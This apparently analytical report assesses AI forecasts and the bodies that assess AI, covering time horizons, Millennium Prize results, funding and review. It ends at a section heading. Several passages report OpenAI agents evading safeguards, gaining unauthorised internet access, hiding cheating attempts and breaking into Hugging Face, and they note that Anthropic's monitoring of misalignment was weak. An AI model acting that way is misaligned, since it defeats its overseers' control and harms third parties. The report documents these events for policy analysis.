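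Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, and that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. The odds are then 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at two hours. This model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours and an 80% time horizon of two hours. METR found in its original study that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

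When LEAP asked about the 80% horizon on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the growth that experts had expected over eight months came in less than three weeks. This reflects less badly on the experts than it may seem to, because the record rises in jumps when METR tests a new model, and they happened to answer just before a big one.

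Their longer forecasts are harder to defend. The median expert thought models would reach eight hours in 2030. For the horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 in December, it has to double about every seven months, in line with METR's trend. To reach eight hours only in 2030, it then has to slow abruptly, doubling every 29 to 39 months. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown, with a doubling every 10 to 20 months. In each edition of its solar projections, the IEA likewise accepted the latest growth and expected it to fade from there. A slowdown is possible, since the trend depends on rapidly growing spending on computing power, but the experts' answers imply that it would start almost at once.

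The panel's experts and superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's mean hardly changed.

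Forecasters who use information well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their forecast should already include any change they can foresee. If the panel revises upwards year after year, that will be good evidence that it reacts too slowly, as EIA's forecasters did when they kept projecting growth in energy use. One rise in nine months is not enough to show this, particularly as only 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a level, while 11% lowered it by that much.

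### Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters from August and September 2025. They estimated how likely AI was to solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 20.4% for 2030 and the median superforecaster 20.5%. For 2040 the median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

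On 8 September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours, building on a strategy by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

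On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

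The first solution came within a year of the survey, which the panel's forecast had made unlikely. The panel gave a 20% chance by the end of 2030, which means only about 4% in the first year if the chance was the same each year. Even so, its members expected AI to make a difference, because 20% was far above the historical rate. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explained his reasoning to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noted that the problems had existed for about 100 years on average and that only one had been solved, which makes one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. The other six problems would accumulate about 32 more problem-years by the end of 2030, so the historical rate gives a 4 or 5% chance that anyone, with or without AI, would solve one.

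Part of the explanation is that the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay institute accepted the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027. He will almost certainly be right, because the wait for a proof announced in September 2026 cannot end before September 2028. An evaluator will give a good score to everyone who gave a low number for 2027, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. A policymaker who took the 2% as a forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2027 would have been badly misled.

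The waiting period also makes the 2030 figure less conservative than it seems. If a solution had to appear by the end of 2028 to count, a 20% chance is about 7% a year. The waiting period hardly affects the 2040 answers, so they are better evidence of what people expected from AI. A quarter of the experts thought it unlikely that AI would even help to solve one of the problems within fifteen years.

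Mayland's own forecast was 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. A rival company solved Navier–Stokes about 20 months after the remark.

Other forecasts were no better. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people predicted when an AI working independently would solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a journal. Their median answer was December 2035. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reported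 that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Williams also reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026. One was, and they had put the chance below 50%, but 10% was still quite a bold forecast. If they were looking about three months ahead, it corresponds to 34% a year, at least five times the rate that the panel's answers had implied a year earlier.

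People may still argue over the question, because a panel of mathematicians would have to agree that the solution was unlikely without AI for it to have "substantially assisted". Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and other mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, they could reasonably say that the problem was about to be solved anyway.

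### Forecasters who expected a lot

The tournament and the panel both chose their members for expertise or accuracy. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, instead invited its readers to forecast 2025. Most of the 421 participants were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. This group seemed the most likely of the three to exaggerate progress.

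The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column below gives the change they predicted as a percentage of the change that occurred, so a figure under 100% means that they expected too little:

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Predicted share of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
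| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

The forecasts were nearly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, when the starting score on that benchmark was 55%, and their median forecast was also too high. Many forecasters had reasoned that scores usually rise quickly towards the maximum once they start to climb.

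On Cybench, some forecasters did not extend the existing trend and wrote only that the benchmark seemed hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because such scores would suggest that their models were dangerous.

The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks the figure was low mainly because the forecasters underestimated how much a model could help people with little training.

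Of the forecasts of AI's progress, the one for revenue was the furthest off. The survey's starting figure was out of date (the correct one was about $6.4 billion), but that explains only part of the error. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. These forecasters had assumed that revenue would keep growing at the same very high rate. That is the boldest of the simple rules for extrapolating, but it still gave too low a forecast because the growth rate rose.

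Outdated data affected LEAP too. Its panellists were told in the survey that generative AI assisted 2% of American working hours, and they forecast that this would rise to 18% in 2030. A later version of the research behind the 2% figure implied that the share was 4.1%. In 1978, William Ascher listed late data among the causes of assumption drag. A delay of a few months matters much more in AI, where revenue can grow fivefold in a year, than it did in population or energy forecasting.

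Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the survey than those who expected them later. The whole group greatly overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

### Economic growth

Official long-range forecasts rarely mention benchmarks, but many depend on economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports forecasts of American economic growth by academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, above typical baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

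The differences in growth rates seem small, but they compound. After ten years, an economy that grows by 2.5% a year is 5% larger than one that grows by 2.0%. After thirty years, it is about 26% larger than one that grows by 1.7% a year, which would greatly change any projection of public debt.

The baselines in this comparison come from private forecasters as well as government agencies, so political vetting and legal rules can't explain much of the gap. CBO has to assume that tax and spending laws stay as they are, but no such rule requires it to expect little from AI. If its growth forecast turns out too low, that will be an error of judgement. The OBR likewise chose its fifty-year baseline, in which productivity growth settles at 1.4% a year. A single rate like this combines whatever the forecasters expect from AI with everything else, so readers can check the AI part against outcomes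 only if the agency publishes it separately.

Nobody knows yet whether 2.5% is closer to the truth. It is itself a fairly conventional forecast, given what the respondents believed about AI. On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person five days, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5%. They cited the decades that past technologies took to spread, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure.

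Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive. Published estimates of AI's economic effect vary just as much. In the University of Pennsylvania's budget model, AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the long run. The OECD, an intergovernmental agency, estimates a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. So a growth forecaster who learned today that AI had solved two Millennium Prize Problems might not need to change the forecast much. The size of the change would depend on whether the same systems can also do ordinary work, and on how quickly employers let them.

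### Predictions that went too far

Industry leaders have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

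Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones, which are probably bolder than what the same people say in private. But company leaders have a reason to predict fast progress, because they need to attract investors and staff. Many have also predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, a timeline most LEAP experts reject.

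The one prediction that came true was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had considered almost impossible. A government that ignored all of the AI companies' predictions would have missed this one and Hassabis's remark about the Millennium Prize Problems. The companies seem to have been better at predicting what their systems could do in mathematics than when other people would use them at work.

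In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects on society will depend more on people and organisations than on its abilities. If they are right, a forecaster could greatly underestimate AI's benchmark scores and still be right to expect slow change in hospitals, courts or the economy.

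Driverless taxis provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected 7.3% in 2027, but Mayland expected only 2.2%, because each city has its own regulators and companies have to build the cars. Mayland still assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 17.3% by 2030, not far below the experts' 20%. An accident followed by a regulatory backlash could stop growth for a year, and he noted that even one flat year would change his forecast dramatically.

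The strongest evidence against the argument is probably the growth in AI revenue, because companies and individuals have to adopt AI before they pay for it. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. Many of them may still be experimenting, in which case productivity could lag well behind revenue.

### Errors without institutions

These results make it hard to blame institutions for all of the status-quo bias in official foresight. The forecasters in the tournament did not need anyone's approval, and they still gave low probabilities to what AI achieved. Funders are also an unlikely cause, because Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long treated advanced AI as a serious risk, helped pay for LEAP, and its influence would probably have led forecasters to exaggerate AI's progress.

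The same superforecasters expected too little from AI and too much from carbon capture, and the AI Digest's readers expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so the errors also don't amount to a general preference for the status quo. A simpler explanation is that these forecasters started from how fast such things usually change, then adjusted for each case, and adjusted too little for AI. Most superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, where the usual rate of change is an excellent guide, so they may have learned to trust it too much in a field that was speeding up.

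Institutions could still make such errors worse or make them last longer. None of these studies can measure this, because none compares an official body's published forecast with what its staff would have answered anonymously. The speed of revision gives some indication. Within about a year, the superforecasters went from expecting AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem at a rate of 4 to 7% a year to expecting it to solve another at a rate of about 34% a year. The OBR published its last two long-term projections in 2024 and 2026. An agency on that schedule that started with the same beliefs as the panel would still have had the old number in print when both proofs appeared.

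## How AI assessment bodies are appointed, funded and reviewed

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament and on the LEAP panel represented only themselves. Many of the AI reports that governments read come from organisations with funders, reviewers and appointed authors, so the pressures described in earlier sections could affect those reports too.

The broadest of these organisations is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members first met in March 2026. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after hosting the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, covers the risks of the most advanced systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired both editions and also co-chairs the UN panel. The OECD has published scenarios of AI up to 2030, and Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models. Epoch AI, METR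 and the Forecasting Research Institute are non-profits, as is the AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

| Body | Who chooses the authors | Who pays | Who controls the text | Own probabilities | Scores past judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund | The members, by "broad consensus" | No | Too early |
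| International AI Safety Report | The chair, whom Britain appointed | Mainly Britain | Chair and writers | No, but quotes others' | Brief comparison, no scores |
| OECD scenarios | OECD staff | Member governments | OECD staff, usually with clearance from a committee of governments | No | Too early |
| British and US institutes | Government departments | Taxpayers | Government departments | Rarely | Little to score, as they mostly test current models |
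| Epoch AI | Itself | Donors, and AI companies for some projects | Itself | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| METR | Itself | Donors; AI companies give free access | Itself, with one known exception | Rarely | New tests check its published trend |
| AI Futures Project | Itself | Donors | Itself | Yes | Yes, for 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Itself | Donors | Itself | Yes | Yes |

### Choosing the authors and the questions

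More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General drew up a list of 40, taking account of expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel, which has two American members, a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

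The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Those who want another term may still care what governments think of them, but that pressure is weaker than a veto over each sentence. According to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries had wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any such channel.

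Bengio had more control over the International AI Safety Report than any single member has over the UN panel. According to Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), he decided the report's scope and selected its writers and senior advisers. Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI for years, but he didn't choose only people who agreed with him. Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor were in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. All three expect AI to change society more slowly than its abilities alone would suggest.

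Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the safety report. So if the same warning appears in both publications, governments should give it less weight than two independent opinions.

Whoever writes the remit can also exclude a subject before anyone starts to draft. The UN panel's remit covers only non-military AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons, even if its members think the danger is serious.

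Ministers have changed the remits of both government institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

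Both institutes kept testing advanced models. In July 2026 American regulators were negotiating pre-release access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. But a minister who can redirect an institute's work can influence what the public learns about AI without changing any results, much as the closure of Global Trends shifted American intelligence towards shorter time horizons.

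### Who pays

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, and says it could not have done its work without them. The report does not give the amounts or conditions of their support.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object to this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They stress that they have no evidence of capture, but argue that outsiders cannot check for it because the panel has published neither the sums nor its members' interests. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and Kahl reports that officials assessed these declarations before the nominations and agreed on recusals where necessary. This protects against conflicts that the UN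 recognises and is willing to act on, but it does little to reassure a government that already distrusts the UN.

A more specific accusation came in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel was close to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A tie to a donor is not evidence that the donor changed a finding. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, which is a more direct interest than a distant donor's.

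The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on one government. Britain provides its secretariat and has promised to keep doing so until participating countries agree on a permanent home, according to the UK government (2025). In April 2025 Britain announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, a research institute that Bengio founded in Quebec. Kahl explains that Mila could hire staff to work on the report under Bengio's direction. The arrangement was practical, but a British minister could end the report by not renewing the money.

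Bengio has another financial connection with the British government. He joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund run by the AI Security Institute, and the fund awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, another non-profit he founded. The government told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing individual grants. Kahl is concerned that each institution checks its own decision while nobody checks how the roles combine, though he does not accuse Bengio of anything.

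Epoch AI has worked for the companies whose progress it measures. OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch introduced in November 2024, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for transparency.

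The secrecy was a failure, but the funding does not seem to have made Epoch lenient. In April 2025 it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of around 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, but an organisation anxious to please its client would be unlikely to draw attention to the lower one. Epoch was also more open about its next big commission. When it published a long report in September 2025 on what AI might look like in 2030, it stated that Google DeepMind had commissioned the work and that the conclusions were Epoch's own.

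METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Access can matter as much as money to an evaluator, because METR cannot evaluate an unreleased model unless the company agrees, and a company that dislikes the result can refuse next time.

Donors fund most of the work at the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch.

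### Who reads the drafts

Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the safety report. A full draft then goes to senior advisers, civil society organisations, companies, and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Company reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers accept comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content.

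Under Britain's original rules for the first report, the writers should seek consensus, explain where and why experts disagree, and note dissenting views if differences remain (the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024)). If the reviewers cannot agree, the chair decides. A government can therefore have its objection noted in the report but cannot remove the sentence it objects to.

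The drawback of this arrangement is that no government has committed itself to the findings. Country representatives agree to promote the report at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice. But the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and a government can easily withdraw. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 edition. China stayed on the list of countries with a nominee.

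The UN panel does not need UN approval for its findings either. Three United Nations University staff help with drafting, and they report to the panel on substance and to the university only on administration. According to Oweke, governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office during the negotiations, because they feared that UN agencies would use the panel to strengthen their own mandates. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies.

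The panel's rules on disagreement are less clear than the safety report's. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel should make decisions. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points were in dispute, how many members objected, or whether those members thought a warning was too weak or too strong. Tucker and colleagues argue that this hides differences that a panel with such varied members should show.

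The panel also worked fast, completing its report within about three months of its first meeting, after one three-day plenary and more than 60 video calls. It planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. Working fast helps keep assumptions current, but it left some errors in the report. The text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to productivity growth by 2030, but according to its footnote, that figure is economists' forecast of productivity growth from all causes. The summary also misstates a finding about American jobs since 1940 as one about jobs in general since 1945. A slower review would probably have caught both errors.

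A company can sometimes control what an evaluator publishes. In August 2025 METR disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5, because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR said that no other report on its website at the time had required such approval.

Cooperating with a company can give assessors access to evidence that the public doesn't see. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had intended. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders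 could tell. METR criticised a company whose cooperation it needs, but outsiders cannot know whether it would have been harsher if it did not need that cooperation.

### Cautious about capabilities

What official bodies have published about AI's abilities offers a check on the worry that they will be too cautious. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people about 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. They wrote that systems could complete "hours-long" projects by 2027–2028 if the trend continued. At that rate, going from 30 minutes to 3.1 hours would take about 18 months, but METR reported a result of 3.1 hours in May 2026, three months after the report came out.

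The report labelled its figure a trend extrapolation, not a forecast. The 30-minute figure was also probably some months old at publication, since a report with this many reviewers needs a cut-off date. Even so, a government that used the 2026 edition to plan for 2027 would have been behind before the summer.

The UN panel's description of possible futures is harder to fault, because it gives no dates or probabilities. It divides the future into the short, medium and long term. The short term includes "mainstream adoption of reasoning models" and early AI agents handling real tasks, which largely describes what was already happening by July 2026. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were in wide use by then, and AI agents at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

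The long term, by contrast, includes self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel mentions dramatic change, but a reader cannot tell whether it expects this in 2030 or 2060. The panel could say it had listed the possibility if the change came in 2029, and nobody could show that it was wrong even if the change had not come by 2050.

The OECD's scenarios at least have a date. Bengio and colleagues reproduce all four of them, each with a historical comparison:

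| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work with a computer and the web | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks | Moore's Law |
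| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. In two of them, AI progresses more slowly than it had recently, so a reader who treats the four as equally likely will put a 50% chance on a slowdown or a stall. In the first scenario, AI's abilities stay largely as they were in 2025. The length of tasks that AI can complete has already risen from 30 minutes to 3.1 hours, which makes that scenario very hard to defend as written. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than in 2025.

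The safety report supplies some of the missing information from a pilot study by forecasters. In the study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%, which they raised to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These figures do not correspond exactly to the OECD's fastest scenario, but they are more informative to a planner than the word "plausible".

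British officials, like the IEA, have difficulty labelling scenarios and predictions consistently. In the foreword to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that the scenarios are not predictions. She then says it is clear that "AI will have a profound impact by 2030", which is a prediction. She also hopes departments will use the scenarios as a shared baseline. If they do, they may all overlook whatever the scenarios omit.

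These judgements fit the complaint about status-quo bias, but the official bodies relied on outside organisations to reach them. The UN panel took its charts of AI progress, investment and revenue largely from Epoch, and both the panel and the safety report use METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The safety report's probabilities come partly from the Forecasting Research Institute. As with the borrowed assumptions that Ascher criticised, a mistake in METR's measurements would now appear in several apparently separate official reports.

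### Describing a danger without forecasting it

The official bodies have been much bolder about danger. In its preliminary report, the UN panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". At the launch, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

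The panel published its first thematic brief, about the Hugging Face break-in, on 21 September. During a test, AI agents at OpenAI had got around safeguards, gained unauthorised internet access and hidden attempts to cheat. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It reached this conclusion about two months after the incident ended, whereas the IPCC would need years. The panel's 40 experts, nominated by governments across five continents, did not settle on a milder conclusion.

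In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that its brief does not predict severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

These positions are consistent, because knowing how harm could occur is different from knowing how likely it is. An engineer can show that a crack could bring down a bridge without knowing whether the bridge will fall this year. The break-in gave the panel good evidence about the mechanism, since it showed agents with unintended goals, the ability to pursue them and an environment that let them. But it was a single incident, and people stopped it, so it is much weaker evidence about how often such behaviour would end in disaster.

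But Bengio's phrase "science cannot guarantee" is compatible with almost any probability. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave about 12%. Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss 20 times its cost, so that it is worth taking if the probability is above 5%. The experts' forecast would justify the precaution, but the superforecasters' would not. A government can't tell from the panel's warning which forecast to act on.

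The panel has a reasonable defence for not giving such a probability. Its mandate is to assess existing research, which contains no reliable way to calculate one. The tournament's figures are opinions from 2022, and the people who gave them went on to underestimate AI's progress. Publishing a number from the UN could give those opinions more authority than they deserve. Still, panel members presumably have views about whether the chance is closer to 1% or 20%, and the public learns about these views only through interviews.

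Hedged wording, like the frequent "could" in Global Trends, can never turn out wrong, so a panel that uses it could be too alarmed or too calm for decades without anyone being able to show it.

### Incentives towards alarm

Some funders of AI assessments have a reason to want dramatic ones. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances most of Coefficient Giving's work, invested in Anthropic in 2021, though he has since moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the same round. He is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported the AI Futures Project.

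An investor in Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI will soon be extremely capable, but could lose if they believe it will soon be extremely dangerous, because governments may then restrict the company. But strict rules could hurt its smaller competitors more. Moskovitz and Tallinn both worried about AI before they invested, so their interest in the subject does not need a financial explanation. AI companies have the clearest incentive, because they have to convince investors that enormous spending on data centres will pay off, and a forecast that the trend will continue to 2030 helps them do that.

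Researchers have incentives too. Someone who has spent ten years studying how people could lose control of AI will find it easier to win grants if the danger seems near, and would find it painful to conclude that it was remote. Self-selection probably matters more than money, because people who already think AI is dangerous are the most likely to take such jobs. This would slant reports in the same direction and be harder to correct, since disclosing funding doesn't address it.

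The organisations have published reassuring results several times, which they would rarely do if these incentives dominated. The Forecasting Research Institute, with money from a foundation that considers AI a serious threat, prominently reported the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk of catastrophe. METR found in a 2025 experiment that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early that year, although they believed the tools had made them faster. After reviewing Anthropic, METR also cautiously agreed that the present risk was low.

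The AI Futures Project is the clearest example of a forecaster overestimating change, and it found the error itself. In early 2026 it compared the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* with what had happened. AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted speed on quantitative measures, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and he was prepared to give up valuable shares to be free to criticise it. This suggests he wasn't exaggerating for money, but sincere forecasters can also expect too much change. The project could find its error because it had written down dates and quantities.

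A panel can create alarm through the subjects it emphasises, even if it exaggerates nothing. Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN panel of putting catastrophic risk in the foreground and covering the harms of existing systems thinly, and they note that this matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. The accusation is only partly fair. The preliminary report covers schools, farming, jobs, human rights and child safety at length, and its summary begins the discussion of risk with sexual abuse material and other harms that are already happening. Their criticism that the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics is better founded.

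The safety report changed its emphasis openly. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly because the UN panel would cover the rest. This division of labour is sensible for officials who read both the safety report and the panel's work. But someone who compares only the two editions of the safety report could easily conclude that experts had become more worried about catastrophe, when only its share of the pages had grown.

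## Procedures that reduce the bias, and their costs

A reader could not have misunderstood the safety report's change of emphasis if its writers had published a list of the topics they dropped and why. Most remedies for status-quo bias work in a similar way. An institution has to write down something it already knows, such as an assumption or a disagreement, so that others can check it later. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on forecasts that look ten years or more ahead:

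| Cause | Remedy | Longest horizon tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baselines | A forecast beside the baseline, and a dated list of assumptions | None |
| Consensus drafting | Averaging many people's probabilities | About three years |
| Consensus drafting | Signed dissent with a number | None |
| Vetting | Independent experts supply the assumptions | Ten years in Chile, about three in Europe |
| Vetting and funders | Public log of requested changes, several funders | None |
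| Missing feedback | Regular scoring | Mostly under a year |

### A forecast beside the baseline

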